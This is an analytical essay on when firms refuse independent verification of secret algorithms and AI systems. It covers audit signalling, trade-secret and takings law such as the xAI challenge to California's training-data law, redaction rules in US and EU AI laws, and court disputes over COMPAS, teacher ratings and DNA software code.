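Bourveau and colleagues found that the companies that never adopted an audit were substantially larger and more profitable than the others, although no auditor had checked their figures. These companies were also more likely to pay dividends, and their shares were harder to trade. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that they attracted investors who wanted income and had little interest in trading. A company whose investors do not ask for an audit loses little by refusing one.

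Better evidence on what refusal signals comes from Britain in 2004, when many private companies became free to drop their audits. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, found that credit ratings rose for companies that kept their audits. These audits gave lenders no more assurance than before, so the ratings rose because the companies had chosen to be audited. Ratings fell for companies that dropped their audits, partly because of what that choice signalled and partly because nobody was checking their accounts any more.

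According to ISCA, the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants, 1,699 companies in the study dropped the audit in 2004, after paying an average of £4,270 for it the year before. The cost model predicts that refusing such a cheap audit will count against a firm, as it did here. Compulsory audits also have a drawback, according to the study, because they prevent good firms from standing out by volunteering.

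### When the harm falls on other people

A firm that cannot risk an inspection can sometimes offer a warranty instead. Grossman shows that a buyer with a complete warranty does not need to know the product's quality, and that a seller who offers less than a complete warranty invites suspicion. This works only if both sides can see when the product has failed and the buyer's behaviour does not affect the chance of failure. An AI developer could promise to compensate business customers for certain errors, and refusing both an inspection and a warranty would look worse than refusing only one.

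But a warranty pays only customers, and a product's defects can also harm people who never bought it. If an employer buys biased hiring software, job applicants suffer. A criminal may use an AI model to break into the bank account of someone who has never heard of the model. Because these victims are not customers, they cannot punish the developer by paying less.

The cost model can include this. Let s be the share of a product's quality that matters to buyers, so that they pay s × v for a product of known quality. The firm at the threshold now has s × t − c = s × t/2, which gives

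t = 2c/s

When c is 0.05 and buyers bear all the consequences, 10 percent of firms stay silent. If buyers bear only a quarter, 40 percent stay silent, and if they bear a tenth, no firm volunteers. Refusal also becomes harder to interpret, because three out of four silent firms have a sound product when buyers bear a quarter of the consequences, compared with none when buyers bear them all.

The history of financial audits is an unreliable guide to AI safety audits. Companies wanted money from the same shareholders and lenders who stood to lose from false accounts. An AI developer's customers have a similar interest in whether the product works and keeps their data private, so voluntary audits of those claims are plausible. They have much less reason to pay for proof that the model would not help a stranger commit a crime. Demand for that proof has to come from someone else, such as a regulator,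 or from courts and insurers that make the developer pay for the harm.

### Other reasons to refuse

A firm might refuse verification for reasons other than protecting secrets or hiding defects. For each motive, the table lists what a firm with only that motive would do and what change in the terms should persuade it to accept verification.

| Motive | Confidential inspection | Published verdict | What should change a refusal |
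|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a trade secret | Accepts, with controls on leaks | Accepts | Inspection on the firm's own computers |
| Hiding a defect | Refuses, or narrows the question | Refuses | Nothing, until it fixes the defect |
| Legal liability | Accepts if only its lawyers see the findings | Refuses | Time to fix faults before publication |
| Fear of creating evidence for lawsuits | Accepts if the auditor keeps no records | Accepts if the verdict avoids the disputed subject | Legal protection for audit records |
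| Embarrassment | Accepts | Accepts, without quotations or examples | A short summary |
| Preventing people from gaming a formula | Accepts | Accepts, without details of the formula | A promise not to publish the details |
| Cost | Refuses | Accepts if someone else pays | An offer to pay |
| Bargaining power | Refuses all but the largest customers | Refuses | A customer it cannot afford to lose |

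The test for claims of secrecy cannot distinguish firms protecting a trade secret from firms that fear embarrassment or gaming, because all of them will accept both an inspection and a published verdict. This does little harm during the inspection, since the auditor sees everything anyway, but it matters when a firm wants to remove a passage from the report.

At that point an outsider can ask who could use the passage. If a competitor could use it, it may contain a trade secret. If only customers trying to beat the system could use it, the concern is gaming. For example, a bank might share its fraud-detection rules with other banks but would never show them to its customers. A passage that nobody could use, such as an engineer's rude message about a manager, is probably just embarrassing.

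A firm that refuses an audit for legal reasons may also be hiding a defect, because a firm that fears liability usually expects an auditor to find something. But any complicated product has some faults, and a firm can reasonably worry that a plaintiff will make a small one look serious. Offering firms 90 days to make repairs before publication would help tell these cases apart. A firm with small faults should accept the offer, while one with a fault it can't repair has little to gain from it. A firm may also fear that an audit will create evidence for a lawsuit, even one unrelated to the claim under audit. For example, a developer in a copyright dispute might refuse to let a safety auditor copy its list of training data, even though its model is safe. Such a firm should become more willing once the dispute is over.

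Refusal is most likely to mislead outsiders when a firm refuses because of cost or bargaining power, since either can look like an attempt to hide a defect. The fee is easy to rule out as the reason if a customer or regulator offers to pay it and the firm still says no, but a young company might struggle more to spare its engineers for a month than to pay the fee. Bargaining power is harder to rule out because a dominant firm can turn down every offer without giving a reason, and outsiders may learn nothing from its refusals until a major customer threatens to leave.

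## Can the law make a firm open its trade secrets?

Customers have little reason to pay for verification when a product's defects harm other people, so a government may have to demand it. In the United States and the European Union, governments have fairly wide powers to make a firm show a trade secret to officials or a court in confidence. Forcing the firm to publish the secret is harder, particularly in the United States, where the Constitution protects trade secrets as property.

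### Reasonable measures

Trade secrets, unlike patents, require no registration. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, valuable information that nobody else knows counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has a nearly identical condition, "reasonable steps under the circumstances".

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a legal filing by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, shows what one developer does to meet this condition. All employees sign confidentiality terms and can open only the datasets they need, and only while a project lasts. The company also runs simulated break-ins. These measures make leaks less likely and give xAI evidence for any later lawsuit that it treated the data as secret.

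A firm can lose legal protection for a trade secret by being careless with it. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator read its data filter without any agreement, the evaluator describes the filter at a conference, and a rival copies it. The developer will struggle to win in court because it did nothing to keep the filter secret. Developers' lawyers will therefore want every visitor to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they will tend to write it broadly because they cannot know which document a future lawsuit will involve. But the law requires only reasonable measures, so a developer can protect its filter and still let the evaluator announce whether the filter works.

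Inspection under a confidentiality agreement does not destroy a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner loses its property right by revealing a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. An auditor who has signed an agreement has that obligation, as employees do. In its motion, xAI notes that courts have issued protective orders for AI training data, which limit who may see the data and how they may use it. xAI cites the orders as evidence that training data can be a trade secret, but they are also evidence that a company's opponents in a lawsuit can examine the data without ending its secrecy.

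A confidentiality agreement protects a firm's legal rights better than it protects the firm's money. If an auditor leaks a secret worth $2 billion, the firm can sue, but a small audit company couldn't pay that much. And once the secret is public, a court can't make it secret again. So even a firm with sound legal protection during an inspection can reasonably ask for controls that make a leak less likely.

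### Pesticides and cigarettes

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto, a chemical company, relied on it in the 1984 case. To register a pesticide, a company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when assessing competitors' products.

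The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data:

- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy, so publication would not be a taking.
- Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise would be a taking.
- From October 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might publish the data and chose to apply anyway, so publication would not be a taking.

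The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. It set aside a lower court's order blocking the law and left Monsanto to seek compensation for any taking, so the government could still publish the secrets, provided it paid. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) incorrectly describes the decision as striking down part of the law.

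A later case extended this protection to companies that had received no promise. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and let the state publish them if that could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the law was a taking. Hattingh explains that the court found the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because the law had long let them keep their ingredients secret.

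Massachusetts had argued that the companies accepted its terms by selling cigarettes there, much as Monsanto had by registering its pesticides, but the court disagreed. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court similarly held that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. A state will therefore find it hard to argue that an AI company gives up its secrets by doing business there.

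Monsanto and the tobacco companies objected to what the government might do with their information after receiving it. Neither Monsanto nor the tobacco companies won a general right to keep information from a regulator.

### xAI and California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets, any cleaning, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

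xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a short summary the next day. It argues that the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets, and that fuller disclosure would take them in two ways. One is a "per se" taking, an outright seizure of property. An owner's right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, xAI argues, and publication would end it without compensation.

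Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no company that has won such a claim over a trade secret and doubts that xAI will be the first. A developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing its filtering rule. xAI concedes something similar for several of the 12 topics, objecting only if the state wants more than a yes or no.

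The alternative claim is that AB 2013 is a "regulatory" taking, a rule that interferes too much with property. Courts decide such claims by weighing the owner's economic loss, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations. On loss and purpose, xAI says only competitors have the skill to use the information, while consumers care about how well a model performs. Hattingh replies that the data's sources and dates can help people judge a model's biases and gaps. Researchers could also use them to check whether test questions leaked into the training data.

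On expectations, xAI points out that it began investing in early 2023, before the bill existed. Hattingh answers that California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in products such as cookware and cleaners, and that a developer in a new industry should have expected regulation. The law's reach back to 2022 is still a weakness, because a company cannot now withdraw a model it has already released. Hattingh also accepts that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest.

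On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The need for secrecy does not excuse a vague claim, because a company can ask to give the judge the details under seal.

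xAI came closer with its argument that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which is less than the likelihood it needed. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a closely fitted rule. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law helps consumers choose between models and so regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts review rules on commercial speech less strictly.

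The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. The law remains in force in the meantime.

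A broad ruling on speech could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that such a ruling could threaten the safety disclosures that California and New York require of frontier developers, and that a ruling on trade secrets would probably threaten them less. Those states' disclosure laws already let developers withhold trade secrets.

The lawsuit is weak evidence that xAI has something to hide, because any firm with valuable data might resist publishing details about it. The summaries released so far also reveal little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. A competitor could do little with that list, and an illustrator could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing.

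### When a regulator asked for trading code

Firms sometimes resist even a regulator's confidential inspection, as a dispute over financial software shows. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules for automated trading. Firms would have had to keep a record of their source code and let the CFTC or the Department of Justice inspect it without a subpoena. Officials could have used the code to reconstruct what a trading program had done if it malfunctioned and disrupted a market.

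Trading firms objected strongly because their code contained strategies that a rival could copy or trade against, and they doubted that the government could keep it safe. Hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees. The firms also wanted the government to still need a subpoena, which the recipient can challenge in court before handing anything over.

The CFTC offered a compromise in November 2016. Its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand approved by a vote of the commissioners. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had criticised the original plan, voted against the new one because it still allowed access without a subpoena. He became the agency's acting head two months later. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted general risk principles for exchanges instead.

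The firms' resistance to confidential inspection has a good explanation other than a defect, which is what such resistance would normally suggest. The CFTC could already subpoena source code, and many of the firms' objections were to losing the safeguard of a subpoena. Their worry about hackers was also reasonable, though officials could have addressed much of it by reading the code on the firms' own computers. Opposition to the 2016 version is harder to justify on grounds of secrecy alone, because the required vote by the commissioners would have prevented casual requests, and a subpoena does not make code any safer once the government has a copy.

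### Source code in trade agreements

Companies also worry that a foreign government will demand their code and pass it to local competitors. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada in effect since 2020, limits such demands. A member country may not require access to source code owned by a person or company from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software.

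The article makes an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. In a footnote, the three governments agreed that handing over code in this way should not harm its status as a trade secret.

This exception covers less than an AI audit might need. If Canada investigated a US developer after an accident, its regulator could ask for the code. But if Canada required every US developer to give its code to a private auditor before selling a model, the developers could argue that the exception does not apply, because it mentions only regulators and courts. The article would not stop the United States from imposing the same rule on its own companies. The article also does not clearly cover model weights, training data or test results,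 which may matter more to an auditor than the code.

An earlier Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP, has a similar clause that covers only mass-market software and exempts software used for critical infrastructure. The clause has no specific exception for investigations, so a regulator would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies at home.

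### Who sees the unredacted text?

Laws on frontier AI mostly let developers remove secrets from what they publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments for each new model. Developers may redact what is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

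SB 53 does not require developers to send the unredacted documents to the state. Developers do send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally, but those are separate documents. The law also has no procedure for reviewing redactions. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could sue over an unnecessary redaction but might have trouble spotting one without seeing the missing text.

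The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, and the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

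The final version of New York's act lets developers redact information on the same grounds as in California and requires them to keep the original for five years, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. It is unclear whether officials still have a right to see the original. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act and might settle the question that way.

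The European Union relies more on confidential inspection. Article 78 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for data that is strictly necessary. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show that it complies, or to investigate a serious risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers in Article 92 and the fines have applied since August 2, 2026. (The Commission's 2025 proposal to delay the act's rules for high-risk AI systems did not change these dates.)

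Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* argues that Article 78 still favours companies. They can claim confidentiality with little evidence, while regulators have to show that each request is strictly necessary, and the act sets no procedure for resolving the dispute. Gauci would give firms 30 days to justify a claim. If a firm failed, regulators would automatically get to see the material in a secure setting. This criticism applies less to general-purpose models, because Article 92 gives the AI Office a clear power to demand access, backed by a fine. But a developer could still delay access by arguing that a request went too far.

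The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. They also publish summaries where this would help to assess or reduce serious risks, but they can remove sensitive commercial information first. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for independent evaluators, though in practice the developer decides what is appropriate until the AI Office objects.

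| Rule | Applies from | Who sees the unredacted text | Who can contest a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | No set procedure, though the attorney general could sue |
| RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | The developer, and possibly the state | Possibly the new state office, through its rules |
| EU AI Act, Articles 78 and 92 | August 2025 and August 2026 | The AI Office and its appointed experts, on request | The AI Office can demand what is missing, and the developer can go to court |
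| EU code of practice | August 2025, for developers that sign | The AI Office | The AI Office, which can compare the two versions |

None of these rules gives the public a formal way to challenge a redaction. If the developer has signed the code, Europeans can at least expect that an official has seen the full text. In California, the public may have only the developer's explanation of what it removed.

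### Exceptions or stewards

Hattingh's 2025 article criticises the American approach with the example of a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the entire description of the test, and the public would not know how it had tested its model. Companies can also stretch the definition of a trade secret to cover information they want to hide for other reasons, and if nobody checks, every redaction is in effect valid.

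Hattingh proposes barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Under the proposal, the attorney general would also receive all redactions and could challenge them after giving the developer a hearing. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials contest claims of secrecy, and the chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

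Hattingh sees some urgency because of the takings cases. If states spend years letting AI companies redact whatever they call a trade secret, the companies may develop a reasonable expectation of secrecy, as the tobacco companies did. A state that later wanted to publish the information might have to compensate them.

Keller and Aplin (2026) argue in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* that broad public-interest exceptions to trade-secret law are likely to be uncertain, cover too much and work badly. They would rather involve third parties in AI transparency, with stewards who act in the public interest.

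In Hattingh's example, a steward could examine the safety test and announce whether it detects the danger it is meant to. The public would get an answer without rivals learning how the test works. The developer would also risk much less than if it published the test. Developers might not bother to invent new safety tests if they expected to have to publish them.

But stewards must be willing to challenge the developer. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to contest a questionable claim of secrecy, so a steward would probably need to answer to someone other than the developer. Stewards may also miss problems that nobody has asked them to look for. Hattingh points out in the article on xAI that people sometimes discover an ingredient is toxic only after its maker discloses it.

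For most technical secrets, a steward seems better, because the public mainly needs to know whether a safety claim is true. An exception is more useful when people need the information itself to protect themselves. For instance, if a developer redacted a flaw that left hospitals using its model open to attack, the state would need the power to release enough detail for the hospitals to act. Under *Monsanto*, the state might have to compensate the developer if the release destroyed a genuine trade secret.

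## What happened when secret algorithms were challenged in court and by researchers?

Courts can order a firm to disclose a trade secret in confidence, but judges have often declined when people challenged software used by American courts, schools and crime laboratories. Outsiders who were able to read the code of one DNA program found a serious undisclosed flaw. An expert who read the code of another DNA program named no specific error when he later testified.

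### A prison sentence and a teaching job

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. COMPAS turns a defendant's criminal record and interview answers into scores from one to ten. Loomis argued that he could not check whether his scores were accurate, because the developer, Northpointe, treats the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

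The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 and did not order Northpointe to reveal the formula. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required each report to warn them that the formula is secret and that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

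Loomis could confirm that he had 12 earlier arrests, but not how much they raised his score or whether the program handled them properly, so the score could be wrong even if the answers behind it were correct. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS works. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief. Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is right, a rival might have gained little from learning the secret formula.

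Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from a company called SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest category. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its algorithms to the teachers or even to the district. The district neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to check them.

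The teachers' union sued, and its expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could but still could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that they had no fair way to contest a score, and dismissed their other claims. The judge wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

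The expert's failure did not prove the scores wrong, and the expert accepted that they correlated with how much teachers improved test results. But scores can be accurate on average and still be wrong for an individual teacher. The district would not promptly correct such a mistake, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores. Houston could have avoided the dispute by requiring an independent check as a condition of purchase.

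### Reading the code of DNA software

After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police found a gun and a ski mask with mixtures of several people's DNA. Ordinary methods could not interpret some of the samples, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a company whose TrueAllele software calculates a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person did

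A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. Nobody can look up the true ratio for a real crime sample, and the calculated ratio depends on assumptions in the code.

Lawyers for the defendant, Corey Pickett, asked for that code. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect it, but only on strict terms (*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2021). Some of these terms prevent leaks, but others mostly make errors harder to find.

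| Term | Effect on leaks | Effect on the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No expert with an interest in competing software | Keeps the code from rivals | Small |
| An isolated computer, with no phones or cameras | Makes copying difficult | Some, since the expert cannot record examples |
| Handwritten notes only | Makes copying slow | Severe for a long program |
| No running of the code | Small on an isolated computer | Severe, since the expert cannot test a suspicious line |
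| No email with other experts | Closes one route for leaks | Large, since the code combines biology, statistics and software |
| Automatic liability of $1 million for a breach | Encourages care | May stop any expert from agreeing |

Cybergenetics' founder, Mark Perlin, said the program had about 170,000 lines of code and estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. The court used his estimate as evidence that reading the code with pen and paper was inadequate. The defence had also proposed using an isolated computer, but wanted its experts to have software tools and be able to take screenshots for a sealed report. The court found this reasonable, and noted that a model order for patent disputes in northern California lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic fine.

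The court ruled in February 2021 that defendants who show a specific need may examine such code, along with bug reports, test records and change logs, under a protective order. According to Cybergenetics' list of rulings, *TrueAllele Source Code*, the trial court issued a protective order on March 1, and a motion for leave to appeal followed three weeks later.

The Appellate Division relied heavily on the history of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge opened FST's code to review, experts found that the program left a location on the genome out of its calculation when certain frequencies there added up to more than 0.97. Neither FST's users nor its published tests had revealed this step.

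Suppose three locations give likelihood ratios of 10, 20 and 0.1. If the locations are independent, the overall ratio is the product of the three, 20. Dropping the third location, which favours the suspect, raises the ratio to 200. The court concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt. It relied on published articles for this account and did not examine the program. One of those articles suggests that the step that drops locations was added to the code after a validation study, in which case the study could not have caught it.

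The court's other main example, a rival program called STRmix, is weaker evidence for the value of reading source code. The court blamed a coding error for false results in 60 cases, but accepted that testing had found STRmix's errors first. Two weeks after the ruling, the company STRmix (2021) published a correction objecting that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

Experts have since read TrueAllele's code as well. Matthews (2022), a computer scientist who worked for the defence, describes *United States v. Ellis* as the first federal case in which a court ordered its disclosure. According to *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021), Cybergenetics had been unwilling to disclose the code, though prosecutors submitted proposed terms for a protective order. The case ended in a guilty plea.

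One of the experts from *Ellis* later testified for Hunter Anderson, who wanted TrueAllele's code after the program linked him to a gun. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Anderson. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, noted that the defence could run TrueAllele itself and had about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with. Five other programs had also given similar results for Anderson's sample. A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 in TrueAllele, but the court saw no evidence connecting that average to this program.

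A footnote in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* adds that the expert who had read the code in *Ellis* did not use that review to identify specific errors. He may have found none that mattered, but he had wanted more access than he got, and the protective order in *Ellis* may have limited what he could say. Anderson's lawyers did not ask the court to relax that order. An order like this lets an expert inspect the code but can prevent later defendants from learning what the expert found. Courts could avoid that by letting the expert publish a short conclusion without details of the code.

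### Are protective orders enough?

The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal trials need no special privilege for trade secrets. Such a privilege lets a firm withhold relevant evidence unless the judge finds that secrecy would hide fraud or cause injustice. She argued that ordinary rules already protect the firm, since a judge can reject an irrelevant or excessive request and limit who sees the rest. Courts do this in civil lawsuits between competitors, who have more reason than a defendant to misuse a secret. The privilege can therefore give a defendant facing prison less access to evidence than a competitor would get in a civil lawsuit.

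The New Jersey court largely agreed. It wrote that intellectual property law was "never meant to justify concealing relevant information from parties to a criminal prosecution", but it still made defendants show why they needed the code.

Vendors reply that inspection endangers their investment. Perlin told the court that at least ten other groups had similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. Prison Legal News' *Defense Attorneys Seek Access to DNA Matching Software's Source Code* reports that the state and the company warned of financial harm in an earlier Pennsylvania case. This risk is a better reason to keep the code off the internet than to withhold it from an expert who has no interest in competing software. STRmix had to show its code to defence experts, and it was still TrueAllele's leading competitor years later.

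The risk grows if every trial brings in a new expert. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele after a challenge. Courts could limit how many experts read the code by sharing the findings of one review.

The vendors' stronger argument is that testing a program is better than reading its source code. Scientists test software on real data and "do not read source code text", Perlin said in a statement from Cybergenetics. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program names the wrong person, which shows whether errors affect results. A study Perlin conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory found a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), Cybergenetics also lets either side in a case test the program.

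But a test covers only the samples and software version used in it. FST had passed several validation studies. In *Pickett*, the technology policy group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Perlin had also co-written seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies presented in *Anderson*. Adams and Matthews (2021), two defence experts in *Ellis*, argued that validating software is different from validating a forensic method in a laboratory.

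Independent testing seems the better first step because it measures the error rate without exposing the code. Reading the code is most useful when the program has changed since its last tests, or when testers need to know which unusual cases to try. For example, testers who had seen the 0.97 threshold in FST's code could have designed samples on either side of it.

### Audits without the firm's permission

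Researchers can sometimes test a secret algorithm without asking its owner. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained public records on more than 10,000 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared their COMPAS scores with their later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of black defendants and about 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk.

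Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that the scores were fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 30 of 100 in a second group. A program rates 48 people in the first group and 24 in the second as high risk, and three quarters of those people reoffend in each group. A high-risk rating then means the same thing in both groups. But the program has wrongly flagged 30 percent of the people in the first group who did not reoffend (12 of 40), and about 9 percent in the second (6 of 70).

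Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues soon proved that an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses when groups reoffend at different rates. This part of the dispute was about which kind of fairness matters more, so disclosing Northpointe's formula would not have settled it.

ProPublica could do its study because the scores and arrests were public. When the results are on a private website, researchers may have to create fake accounts or collect data in ways the site forbids. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to use fictitious profiles to test hiring sites for discrimination, but feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a site's terms of service is not a crime under the act. The decision did not stop companies from suing such researchers or closing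 their accounts.

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory. The project relied on a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. Facebook said that the extension collected people's data without their consent, and it also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

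Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not copy the posts of volunteers' friends. Privacy would have been a good reason to block the extension if it had. Facebook could have checked the code too and asked for specific changes.

### When the law requires a published audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and a published summary of the results. The summary compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of the group it selects most often, the first group's impact ratio is 0.75. A competitor could learn almost nothing about the tool's formula from that ratio, so trade secrecy is a poor reason for an employer not to publish it.

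For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which lets employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The students could not tell an exempt employer from one hiding a bad result.

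The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. Employers' silence would be more informative if every employer had to state whether it used a covered tool.

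### Vetted researchers in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply through a regulator for non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must study risks to society that the act covers, be independent of commercial interests, show they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves the project, it sends the platform a request for the data.

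A platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose, and the regulator decides. The act's introductory text adds that commercial interests should not be a reason to refuse data the research needs. A platform worried about its recommendation formula could therefore propose that researchers analyse the data on a secure computer, but it could not refuse outright.

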